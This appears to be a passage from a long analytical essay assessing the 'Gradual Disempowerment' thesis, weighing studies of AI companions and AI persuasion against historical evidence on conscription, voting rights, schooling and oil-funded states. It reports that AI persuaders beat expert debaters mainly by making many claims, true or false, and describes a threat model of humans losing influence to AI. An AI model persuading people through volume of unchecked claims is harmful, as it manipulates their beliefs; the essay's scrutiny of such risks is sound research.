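The paper's second worry would apply even if every reader and editor were human. Websites already show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep whichever holds their attention longest. AI could generate and test far more versions of web pages, stories and political slogans. People would do all the choosing, but what they respond to in a few seconds may not be what they would want on reflection. Kulveit and his co-authors expect more addictive entertainment and more extreme ideologies. They also expect customs built up over centuries to disappear before anything workable replaces them. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they would have less time to learn about each new danger.

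*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that first impressions of chatbots mislead. The researchers altered a language model's internal workings to make it more or less eager to befriend its user. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Users of the friendlier versions also felt sadder at parting, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. The researchers detected no benefit to mental or social health over the four weeks.

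A company that chose between these versions based on users' first reactions would therefore overestimate how much people would like the friendly ones later. The market may already be moving toward friendlier models. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friend-seeking behaviour rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Before the trial, 33 per cent of the same participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots like ChatGPT, and 8 per cent did so weekly. The evidence that this isolates people is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. Lower in-person contact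 accounted for only a small drop in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra engagement. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so people with less company may have turned to chatbots more.

Experiments don't settle it either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. In a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. But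 the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation rather than the time people spent, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot for longer.

Besides well-being, the cultural argument concerns the beliefs people pick up from those they talk to. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversation changed participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Those beliefs affect whether people would support legal rights for AI systems.

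### How well AI persuades

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, first reported in June and extended with a follow-up in September. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who had chatted to an AI about something neutral. To help the human persuaders, the researchers recruited debaters, including four world champions, let them help choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

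| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's effect varied a little between experiments, so the two columns do not add up to the same total in every row. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching helped them slightly, but not enough for the researchers to rule out chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by less than 7 pence.

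When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at the speed and length of a human debater, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. These results fit the worry about speed better than the worry about machine selection, since people had told the AI what to argue.

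When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. One conversation with a persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to change anyone's politics for long, but these experiments did not test whether many conversations would.

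### Productive but marginal

Kulveit and his co-authors give the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of mild cultural disempowerment. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media have spread cultural knowledge and strengthened links between tribes. Yet these cultures have little influence on the states where their members live. Human culture could end up in the same position, with people making more and better art than ever but no longer steering the larger culture around them.

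The comparison is useful because it separates output from influence, which people easily confuse, but it is a poor guide to how the loss would happen. Settlers and governments took Indigenous land by force and sent children to schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without a conqueror. Another difference is that the dominant culture in North America consists of people, who can be ashamed of what their ancestors did and change the law.

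In the severe version of the argument, AI systems make culture mostly for one another, and it changes too fast for anyone to follow. People might become a resource in ideological contests they barely understand. This could happen only if AI systems sustained ideas without human readers, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

### Whether people would fall for it

Tom Davidson, the AI researcher who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the historical argument that culture has had to keep people productive, and so alive, and that this limit would disappear once nobody needed human labour. He is less convinced that culture would then turn against people. If humans still have most of the money, he expects that producers will have to please them. He also expects people who fall for destructive content to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are doing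 well. An ideology that called for human extinction would also have to overcome a strong instinct to stay alive. He grants that anti-human cultures become much more likely if people have already lost their wealth and legal protection.

Copying successful people protects against harm only when others can see the harm in time. It would probably protect people against a drug craze created by AI, but it would do little against a habit that slightly reduces everyone's attention or political interest each year, because no one would look obviously harmed.

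Kulveit replies that consumers' wants aren't fixed, because culture does much to form them. He notes that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, most of whom have hardly any money, influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. A reply on Kulveit's behalf is that humans already run clickbait farms, so human ownership doesn't prevent bad culture. This is a fair point, because owners of a media company want it to make money, whatever it does to its audience. But clickbait shows only that people will make and consume bad culture, not that they will give up their influence altogether.

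One commenter compares AI media with Voltaire, whom the French court read even though he attacked its privileges, because few writers on its side were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of all content and their opponents paid for the rest, that 1 per cent could be just as entertaining and more than anyone had time to read, so people who preferred it could choose it. The commenter also hopes that, in open competition, AI will persuade people to give up power only where they should.

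That hope looks doubtful because Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The point about the 1 per cent is stronger, but it assumes that people can find the content they would prefer. The effects of a single conversation fade, so lasting influence probably depends on reaching people repeatedly, which the companies that run the largest apps can do far more easily than a small campaign.

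The fading also counts against the idea that AI media could deceive most people about their own interests for decades, at least where daily life contradicts the message. People know when they can't pay the rent, whatever the news reports, but daily life gives them no such reminder if their vote matters a little less every year.

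## Historical evidence on soldiers, workers and political rights

Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that a vote protects people for long once the state no longer needs them. States have relied on their citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this reliance explains much of why governments extended political rights and built schools. Even autocrats needed people, at least to staff the police and refrain from revolt. Historians and social scientists have tested parts of this claim, and the evidence differs considerably depending on whether rulers needed people to fight, work or stay quiet.

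### Bargaining for men and money

The idea that rulers granted political rights in return for soldiers and money comes largely from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) covers a thousand years of European history. Rulers were nearly always at war or preparing for it, and they needed soldiers, food and money from their subjects. When they took these by force, people hid their grain, fled or rebelled, and putting down revolts used up soldiers needed for war. So rulers bargained instead, calling assemblies that could refuse a levy, confirming old privileges and opening courts to complaints. Representative states grew out of these settlements without anyone having planned them.

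Changes in how states raised armies gave more people bargaining power. Many early rulers hired mercenaries, often foreigners, to whom they owed little beyond wages. After the French Revolution, states conscripted huge numbers of their own people. To do that, they had to deal directly with villagers they had previously governed through local lords, and the villagers could make demands in return.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses Tilly's account to argue that reliance on citizens pushed states towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. The account itself is less comforting, because rulers bargained with whoever controlled the men and the money, and often that was not the men themselves. In Brandenburg in 1653, the nobles voted the elector funds for a standing army, and in return he confirmed their authority over their peasants. The bargain left the peasants worse off, even though the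 elector needed them.

He also compared these states with many that became independent after 1945 and received weapons, training and money for their armies from the superpowers or former colonial rulers. The newer states had less need to bargain with their own people for the means of war, and Tilly thought this helped to explain why their officers so often seized power. This is the closest his book comes to testing what happens when rulers don't depend on their people in this way, but the comparison is only suggestive because the new states differed from early modern Europe in so many other ways.

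### Conscripts and taxes on the rich

The clearest quantitative evidence about soldiers concerns taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy so that the burden of war would fall more fairly. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they used a longer record of inheritance taxes to test whether mass mobilisation or a wider vote raised taxes. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared how much taxes changed in countries that mobilised a mass army, or widened the vote, with how much they changed over the same years in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence for an effect of mass mobilisation and little for an effect of the vote.

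The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), separately tested the effect of war on top income tax rates in a large sample of rich countries. She too found that wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served raised the rates substantially. She attributes progressive income tax to war rather than democracy.

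Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that even when states needed mass armies, war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expected to lose wealth in the war and pressed for lower taxes.

Conscripts could rarely win concessions by refusing to serve, because the law punished those who did. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, their explanation is that politicians could appeal to fairness, saying that if the state took the poor man's sons it should take the rich man's money. Such an appeal works only if the people hearing it have some power to act on it. Another review, EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, reports that supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as the memory of the world wars faded. In the United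 States the top tax rate stayed at 70 per cent or more until 1980, so the gain lasted for decades after the mass army that produced it, and then shrank.

### Conscripts and the vote

Campaigners for the vote used the same argument. Swedish reformers demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" around the time Sweden introduced conscription in 1901. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from 19, but barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

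Across countries, though, conscription and voting rights often didn't go together. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, and until 1918 the biggest taxpayers had far more weight in elections to its parliament. Russia conscripted men of all classes from 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when its army was made up of volunteers.

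*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tracks the share of people who could vote in 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938. Being at war raised that share by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the short run. But war did not help predict when countries passed reforms, although it should have if rulers were granting the vote in exchange for military service. The study records whether a country was at war and, in one version, how many people died, so it does not isolate the effect of conscription.

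### The threat of revolt

Aidt and Jensen mainly set out to test a hypothesis that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed from 2000 onwards. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a small ruling elite extends the vote to avoid revolution, even though the new voters will tax it. Extending the vote is harder to undo than a promise of bread or money, which the elite could break once the protesters went home.

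In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, an elite facing a serious threat extends the vote when

σ > (y_A − y_D) / (1 − β)

Here σ is the cost to the elite of putting down the threat by force, y_A and y_D are the elite's yearly benefits under autocracy and democracy, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the elite gives to next year compared with this one. If the elite would lose 1 unit a year under democracy and β is 0.95, the right-hand side is 20, so the elite represses if σ is below 20 and shares power if it is above 20. Anything that lowers σ, as automated police might, makes the elite less likely to extend the vote.

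Because a revolution that a reform prevented can't be measured directly, Aidt and Jensen looked at revolutions abroad, from which both rulers and rebels could learn what might happen at home. They recorded 42 occasions in Europe when at least two armed groups with substantial popular support held important parts of a state for a month or more, and based their main results on the 16 largest. In some versions of the analysis, they gave more weight to events in nearby countries. News travelled quickly enough for this approach to make sense, since English newspapers reported the Paris revolution of July 1830 by 3 August.

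One extra revolution abroad was associated with an increase of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men with the vote. Because countries seldom took the vote back, the model implies a long-run gain of about 30 points. An extra revolution also raised the odds of a suffrage reform that year by 75 per cent, which would take a country's chance of reform from 4 per cent to nearly 7 per cent. The effect was larger in countries close to the revolution and smaller in more unequal countries, where the elite had more to lose from democracy.

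This is good but not conclusive evidence for something that nobody can observe directly. Revolutions came in waves, and so did liberal ideas. When Aidt and Jensen controlled for anything that affected all of Europe in a given year, their estimate shrank a little and the evidence for it weakened but did not disappear. To test the role of ideas separately, they counted how many of some 370 European champions of liberty lived in each country and how many lived abroad. Neither count had a significant effect. They also calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the whole result.

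Concessions of political rights were often small. Lord Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His act gave the vote mainly to the middle classes, who might have supplied a revolution's leaders. Governments in Russia and much of Eastern Europe commonly relied on repression instead. Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal lost their democracies between the world wars, when their governments still needed soldiers and workers.

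Unlike the other forms of dependence, the threat of revolt does not rely on people's labour being useful to the ruler. Automating jobs would therefore not remove this reason for sharing power, so long as rulers still feared revolt. Strikes do rely on the state or employer needing workers, and the evidence that they won the vote is weaker. An earlier study of 12 Western European countries linked strikes to franchise reform from 1880, but Aidt and Jensen report that the link disappears when the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries or for shocks common to all of them.

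### Schools that taught obedience

*Gradual Disempowerment* also says that states invested in mass education because they wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army. It calls universal schooling and broad political participation "necessary responses to the state's dependence on its citizenry". One of the two works it cites for that sentence is by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose findings suggest otherwise.

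Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that rulers expanded primary schooling after frightening episodes of mass violence to teach poor children to accept their place. She compiled primary enrolment figures for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015. In the 12 countries that had a civil war under an undemocratic government, about 20 per cent of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school just before the war. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than the trend in countries without a civil war would have predicted.

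Paglayan's case study is Chile. In 1859 rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama came close enough to success to alarm the government. A month after the rebellion ended, President Manuel Montt told Congress that schools were needed to correct the bad habits of the masses. National school bills had failed in 1843 and 1849, but Congress passed one in 1860. The government concentrated its new schools in Atacama, which by her estimate would have had 26 per cent fewer without the rebellion. Neighbouring Coquimbo had similar mines but a weaker revolt, and got far fewer new schools. The schools can hardly have been a concession, since the rebels wanted the Church out of public affairs and the new curriculum taught Catholic doctrine.

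Prussia, the model for many other countries, had similar aims. Frederick II wanted village children to learn enough not to steal or murder, but not so much that they left to become clerks. His advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum that would be worthless to anyone seeking a job in the city, according to an account by Paglayan quoted in *Obedience School*, Econlib's review of her later book. England, where industry first needed factory workers, was behind much of Europe in primary schooling.

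Paglayan's article therefore does not support the claim that states educated people because they needed their skills. The sentence that cites it is broad enough to still be true, because a government that fears rebellion does depend on people's obedience. But read that way, the example no longer shows institutions serving people. A ruler who needs consent can either do what people want or teach them to want less, and the schools Paglayan studied were an attempt at the second. Her evidence better supports the worry that states will use culture to make people easier to govern.

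The need for workers and soldiers played some part in expanding schools elsewhere. Paglayan accepts that industrial policy better explains the expansion in the Soviet Union of the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s, and that other researchers have linked wars between states to school reforms in nineteenth-century Europe. She also warns that countries with civil wars may have been changing in other ways at the same time, and that we can't infer what schools achieved from rulers' motives. For example, children taught to read so that they would obey could also read other things. The United States also fits her account poorly. According to Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, almost all white men there could vote before mass schooling began, and newly freed Black Southerners pressed for schools after the Civil War.

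### South Korea and Taiwan

Kulveit and his co-authors cite South Korea and Taiwan as cases in which autocrats had to invest in education and the rule of law, and so brought about democracy two generations later. They give no source for this. Both governments did educate their people quickly while industrializing, which fits the claim about needing workers much better than Paglayan's evidence does, but it is less certain that education led to democracy.

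South Korea's rulers agreed to a direct presidential election in June 1987, after weeks of huge protests in which students were prominent and a year before Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games. Seven years earlier the army had put down an uprising in Gwangju and killed at least 160 people. Schooling probably helped to create the protesters, but the rulers seem to have conceded because of the threat of revolt. Taiwan became a democracy with much less disorder. Its ruling party tolerated an opposition party in 1986, ended 38 years of martial law in 1987 and held the first direct presidential election in 1996. Elite decisions seem to have mattered more there than in South Korea.

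The rule of law is an unlikely explanation, because both governments jailed opponents under emergency powers for decades. During those decades, both also conscripted young men to face a heavily armed enemy. If the need for soldiers and skilled workers were enough to bring democracy, both should have become democracies sooner. Singapore has one of the best-educated workforces in the world, and the same party has governed it since 1959. Primary education also mostly did not predict who got the vote in Aidt and Jensen's European data.

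### Ideas, parties and divided elites

Some extensions of the vote had little to do with the state's needs. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, after a long campaign by women's organisations. French women did vital work in munitions factories during the First World War, but the Senate rejected votes for women in 1922, and they did not get the vote until 1944. Aidt and Jensen deliberately left women's suffrage out of their measure, so their results do not cover these cases.

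Party competition explains other reforms. In 1867 a minority Conservative government in Britain passed a wider reform than the Liberals had proposed the year before, partly to take the issue away from them. Large demonstrations had taken place in London between the two proposals, so fear and party advantage are hard to separate as motives. A related theory is that part of the elite may want more voters because politicians would then have to provide public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours. This motive should be strongest in growing cities, but urbanisation had little effect on reform in Aidt and Jensen's analysis.

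A revolution abroad might also lead to voting reform by strengthening reformers within a divided elite. If so, Aidt and Jensen reasoned, a peaceful reform abroad should help reformers too. They found that such reforms had no effect on the share of men with the vote but did make a reform at home in the same year more likely, so their test does not rule this explanation out.

### Needed but not free

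Serfdom and slavery are the hardest cases for the claim that people gain rights when the powerful need them. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. English landlords tried to hold wages down by law but largely failed, and serfdom declined. In much of Eastern Europe, landlords short of workers bound their peasants to the land over the following centuries, and a Russian law code of 1649 let landlords recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that labour scarcity can motivate coercion. Where land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so a landowner can live off their work only if the state stops them from leaving.

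The American South shows that people whose labour is essential can still be denied political rights. By 1860 cotton made up more than half the value of American exports, and enslaved people grew most of it. Their owners depended on them but could deny them rights because patrols, courts and overseers made it extremely dangerous to leave or refuse to work. The Civil War changed this for a time. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, and by 1870 the Constitution had abolished slavery and barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. Southern states then took the vote from most Black men, even though planters still depended on their labour. Many Black Southerners could not vote until 1965, though Black Americans had fought in both world wars.

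Democracies also support people whose work and military service they don't need. Britain introduced pensions for poor people over 70 in 1908, and every rich democracy now spends heavily on the old and on people too disabled to work. Voters support this spending because they have relatives who need it, expect to grow old themselves, and often think it right. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that pensioners depend on institutions that workers and soldiers still sustain. That may be true, but we can't settle the question from historical evidence, because every state so far has depended on the work or military service of a substantial part of its population.

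### Why rulers could not simply refuse

War made it risky for rulers to keep a small, obedient army and a poor, quiet population, even if they preferred this to bargaining with their subjects. Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806 with an army that drew on mass conscription, and the Prussian government responded by abolishing hereditary serfdom in 1807 and conscripting its own people in 1814. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes et al., International Studies Quarterly, 2024) argues more generally that competition between states can in practice force them to adopt an effective form, whatever their rulers or citizens would prefer.

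Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over other forms of organisation because they standardised things like weights and measures and were better able to wage war. *Technological change and the international system*, which covers two centuries, finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among several states, because leaders fear attack or coercion. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, however, concludes that competition between states can produce large, decentralised empires as well as centralised states. It also questions Tilly's starting point, because leaders try to get all the resources they can whether or not a foreign enemy threatens them.

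If competition did force rulers to make concessions, it was because free and motivated people made states stronger. The same competition would work against people if relying on machines made states stronger still.

Of the three forms of dependence, the need to avoid revolt is the best-supported cause of wider voting rights. There is strong evidence that the need for soldiers led to taxes on the rich, but the evidence that it widened voting rights is mixed. The evidence is weakest for the need for workers, because rulers could often force people to work. People gained from being needed only when they could also refuse, rebel or leave, and when rulers stood to lose more by stopping them than by giving way.

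## Historical evidence on taxes, oil revenue and accountability

The rulers in Tilly's account bargained with their subjects over war finance because they had few other ways to raise money, whereas a ruler with an oilfield has another source. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites oil-funded states as governments that already depend less on their citizens, and predicts that states funded by taxes on AI profits will become unresponsive in much the same way. Oil-funded states are its only present-day example of governments that can do without their citizens' money, and political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil makes governments less responsive.

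### The rentier state

Economists use "rent" for income from owning something scarce, such as land or a mine, rather than from work. Hussein Mahdavy applied the idea to governments in a 1970 study of Iran. It became widely known through *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. According to a Gulf Research Meeting retrospective, the two had not come across Mahdavy's work.

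Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, sets four conditions for a rentier state. Rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people produce them, and the government receives most of them. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue, and 2 to 3 per cent of the workforce produced and distributed it. Beblawi requires the rents to come from abroad because they can then support a whole country without the productive class at home that domestic rents would require.

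He then describes two ways such a state escapes pressure from its people. People who pay almost no tax ask for less say in how the government spends its money. The government also buys loyalty. Kuwait's ruler in the early 1950s, Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Gulf governments gave a job to almost any citizen who wanted one, and required foreign companies to sell through local agents, who took a share.

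Later writers added a third channel, repression. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) collects case studies that suggest it, including one of the Republic of Congo, where an oil boom in the 1990s paid for larger armed forces and a special presidential guard. Under repression, people may want democracy as much as anyone else does, but their government can afford to stop them. This matters for any comparison with AI because repression takes people to carry it out, and a state may need very few of them if its citizens have lost interest in politics.

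Specialists on the Middle East disagree about whether taxation makes rulers more accountable. Jill Crystal found that rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. Replying to arguments of this kind, John Waterbury wrote that heavy taxes in the region had often provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy.

### Whether oil keeps countries undemocratic

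Nearly every oil-rich state in the Middle East has been authoritarian since independence, so studying them alone cannot separate the effect of oil from the effects of religion, colonial history or anything else they share. Ross therefore compared 113 states around the world between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and related the score to the country's fuel exports five years earlier, as a percentage of GDP. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, the year and how democratic the country had previously been.

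Each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower on the scale. A country at the 1995 level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, about 45 per cent, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower than one with no fuel exports. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports, which employ many people and seldom bring revenue directly to the government, did not. The oil effect shrank by about 60 per cent when Ross controlled for factors specific to the Arabian Peninsula, but it remained statistically significant.

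To look for the channels, Ross added measures of each one and checked how much of the oil effect disappeared:

| Measure added | Change in the estimated oil effect | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on goods, income, profits and capital gains | 17 per cent smaller | More tax went with more democracy, but only within about a year |
| Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7 per cent smaller | Effect on democracy lasted at least three years |
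| Military spending as a share of national income | 6 per cent smaller | Only weak evidence of an effect on democracy |
| Armed forces as a share of the workforce | 7 per cent larger | Oil states did not have significantly larger forces |

Of the channels tested, taxes account for the largest share of the effect, but only about a sixth. Each test used a somewhat different set of countries, so the rows can't be added together to give a complete explanation.

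Ross reported in a footnote that his main result, the link between oil and democracy, was no longer significant when he used country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time. This method removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial past, so the link should disappear if oil states were undemocratic for some lasting reason unrelated to oil. It could also disappear because most oil states had plenty of oil and little democracy throughout the 27 years studied, which left few changes to compare.

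Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) argues that comparisons between countries over short periods mistake lasting national differences for an effect of oil. Using data going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo tested whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, eight did, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a wider analysis of 163 countries, which also allowed for changes common to all of them in a given year, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

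Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Data from most of the two centuries could not show an effect of oil wealth, because before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person per year, and in 1949 only four did. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in most oil-exporting developing countries nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

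If oil hinders democracy by putting money in the government's hands, the effect should appear only after that change. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so more than twice as often. With the threshold for oil production raised to $500 per person, the difference was fivefold. Andersen and Ross then added a break around 1980 to Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, keeping its fixed effects, and found that oil was associated with less democracy after the break.

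They also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis of 53 countries has no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratized much faster. This is a fair criticism of that analysis, but not of the 163-country one, which includes countries without oil.

The effect is less impressive than the fivefold difference suggests. With a break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a fairly large difference between countries, lowered the democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, it lowered the score by 4.7 points. The estimate is imprecise, since moving the break by four years changes it so much. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because they lack reliable data on it. Another possible cause is foreign protection. After the price shocks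 of the 1970s, Western governments had strong reasons to keep friendly oil monarchies in power, and in 1991 an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's ruling family by force.

The evidence is firmer for the narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which Ross (2013) calls robust in a review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Andersen and Ross report that other studies find oil income has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman finds that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases in mineral income change the political system only slightly. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point out that the United States and Canada industrialised with the help of large resource revenues and stayed democratic.

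Kulveit and his co-authors worry chiefly that governments which now answer to their citizens will stop doing so. But oil seems to help rulers who have never had to answer to anyone stay that way. That is a reason to worry about today's autocracies if AI makes them rich, but it gives much less support to the forecast for today's democracies.

### Taxing people and giving their government money

Comparisons of whole countries cannot settle how much oil itself affects accountability, because countries with oil differ from those without it in too many other ways. Researchers have found better comparisons within countries, where chance or a formula decided who paid tax or which towns received money.

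The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and published the results in 2020. The provincial government sent collectors from door to door in some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. For most residents it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax. The share who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Weigel measured political participation by whether people came to government town hall meetings or handed in an evaluation of the government's work. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, even though taking part cost the average person roughly a day's household income.

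This is the cleanest evidence that taxing people makes them want a say. If only those who paid had responded, more than four in ten of them would have had to start taking part, so the collectors' visits probably also prompted some people who paid nothing. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also came to see the provincial government as more capable and more legitimate. They may have taken part partly because engaging with the government now seemed worthwhile, and not only to demand something in return for their money. The experiment did not test whether the government gave them more influence. It also measured the effect of starting to tax people, and a population that has voted for generations might keep voting after its tax bills stop.

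Two 2013 studies in Brazil examined how officials behave when money arrives without local taxes. Brazil's federal government pays towns by a formula that jumps at fixed population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than an almost identical town just below it. Fernanda Brollo and three co-authors used these jumps to compare towns and found that the better-funded ones had more corruption, as recorded by federal auditors, and less-educated candidates for mayor. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied towns that received royalties from offshore oil. The towns reported spending much more on public services, but surveys and official records showed little improvement in those services or in people's incomes.

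In a 2017 study, Lucie Gadenne found that when Brazilian towns joined a programme that helped them collect their own taxes better, they used the extra revenue to improve schools. Extra transfers from the federal government had no such effect. Luis Martínez found a similar contrast in Colombia, where towns' tax revenue rises when officials update property values and their oil royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. A given increase in tax revenue improved school enrolment, water quality and infant survival more than the same increase in royalties did. Increases in royalties were followed by more disciplinary cases against local officials.

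The Brazilian comparison is weaker evidence than Weigel's experiment because towns choose whether to join a tax programme, and a mayor who improves tax collection may also be more likely to build schools. Still, the results from the two countries agree, and they make it likely that the source of a government's money affects how honestly it spends that money. None of these towns could abolish elections, however, because they belonged to national democracies, so the results show voters getting worse value from governments that still needed their votes.

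### Norway, Botswana and the order of events

Norway is the usual counterexample. It adopted its constitution in 1814 and had given almost all adults the vote by 1913. Oil companies found the first big field in its part of the North Sea in 1969. Parliament later set up a fund to hold the state's oil revenue, and governments have mostly followed a rule to spend only about as much as the fund is expected to earn.

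On this account, strong institutions existed before the money arrived and determined what happened to it. This fits Ross's estimates, in which a new oilfield does far more harm in poor countries than in rich ones. In his model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

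But Norway is a weaker test than it looks, because its government never stopped needing its taxpayers' money. Its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, against 46 per cent in Kuwait, and Norwegians have kept paying high income taxes and a 25 per cent tax on most purchases. Norway is evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but not of what happens when a democracy no longer needs its taxpayers.

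Botswana comes closer. It became independent in 1966, prospectors found diamonds there a year later, and by 1995 its mineral exports were worth 35 per cent of GDP, the highest figure on Ross's list. By his estimate, that should have lowered its democracy score by about 1.6 points out of 10, yet Botswana has held regular multi-party elections since before independence. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2003 that older institutions explain this. Tswana chiefs had long been obliged to hear criticism in public assemblies, which British rule left largely intact. The same party won every national election until 2024, when it lost heavily during a slump in diamond sales. That defeat is consistent with diamonds having helped to buy loyalty, although voters in countries without diamonds also punish governments for bad economies.

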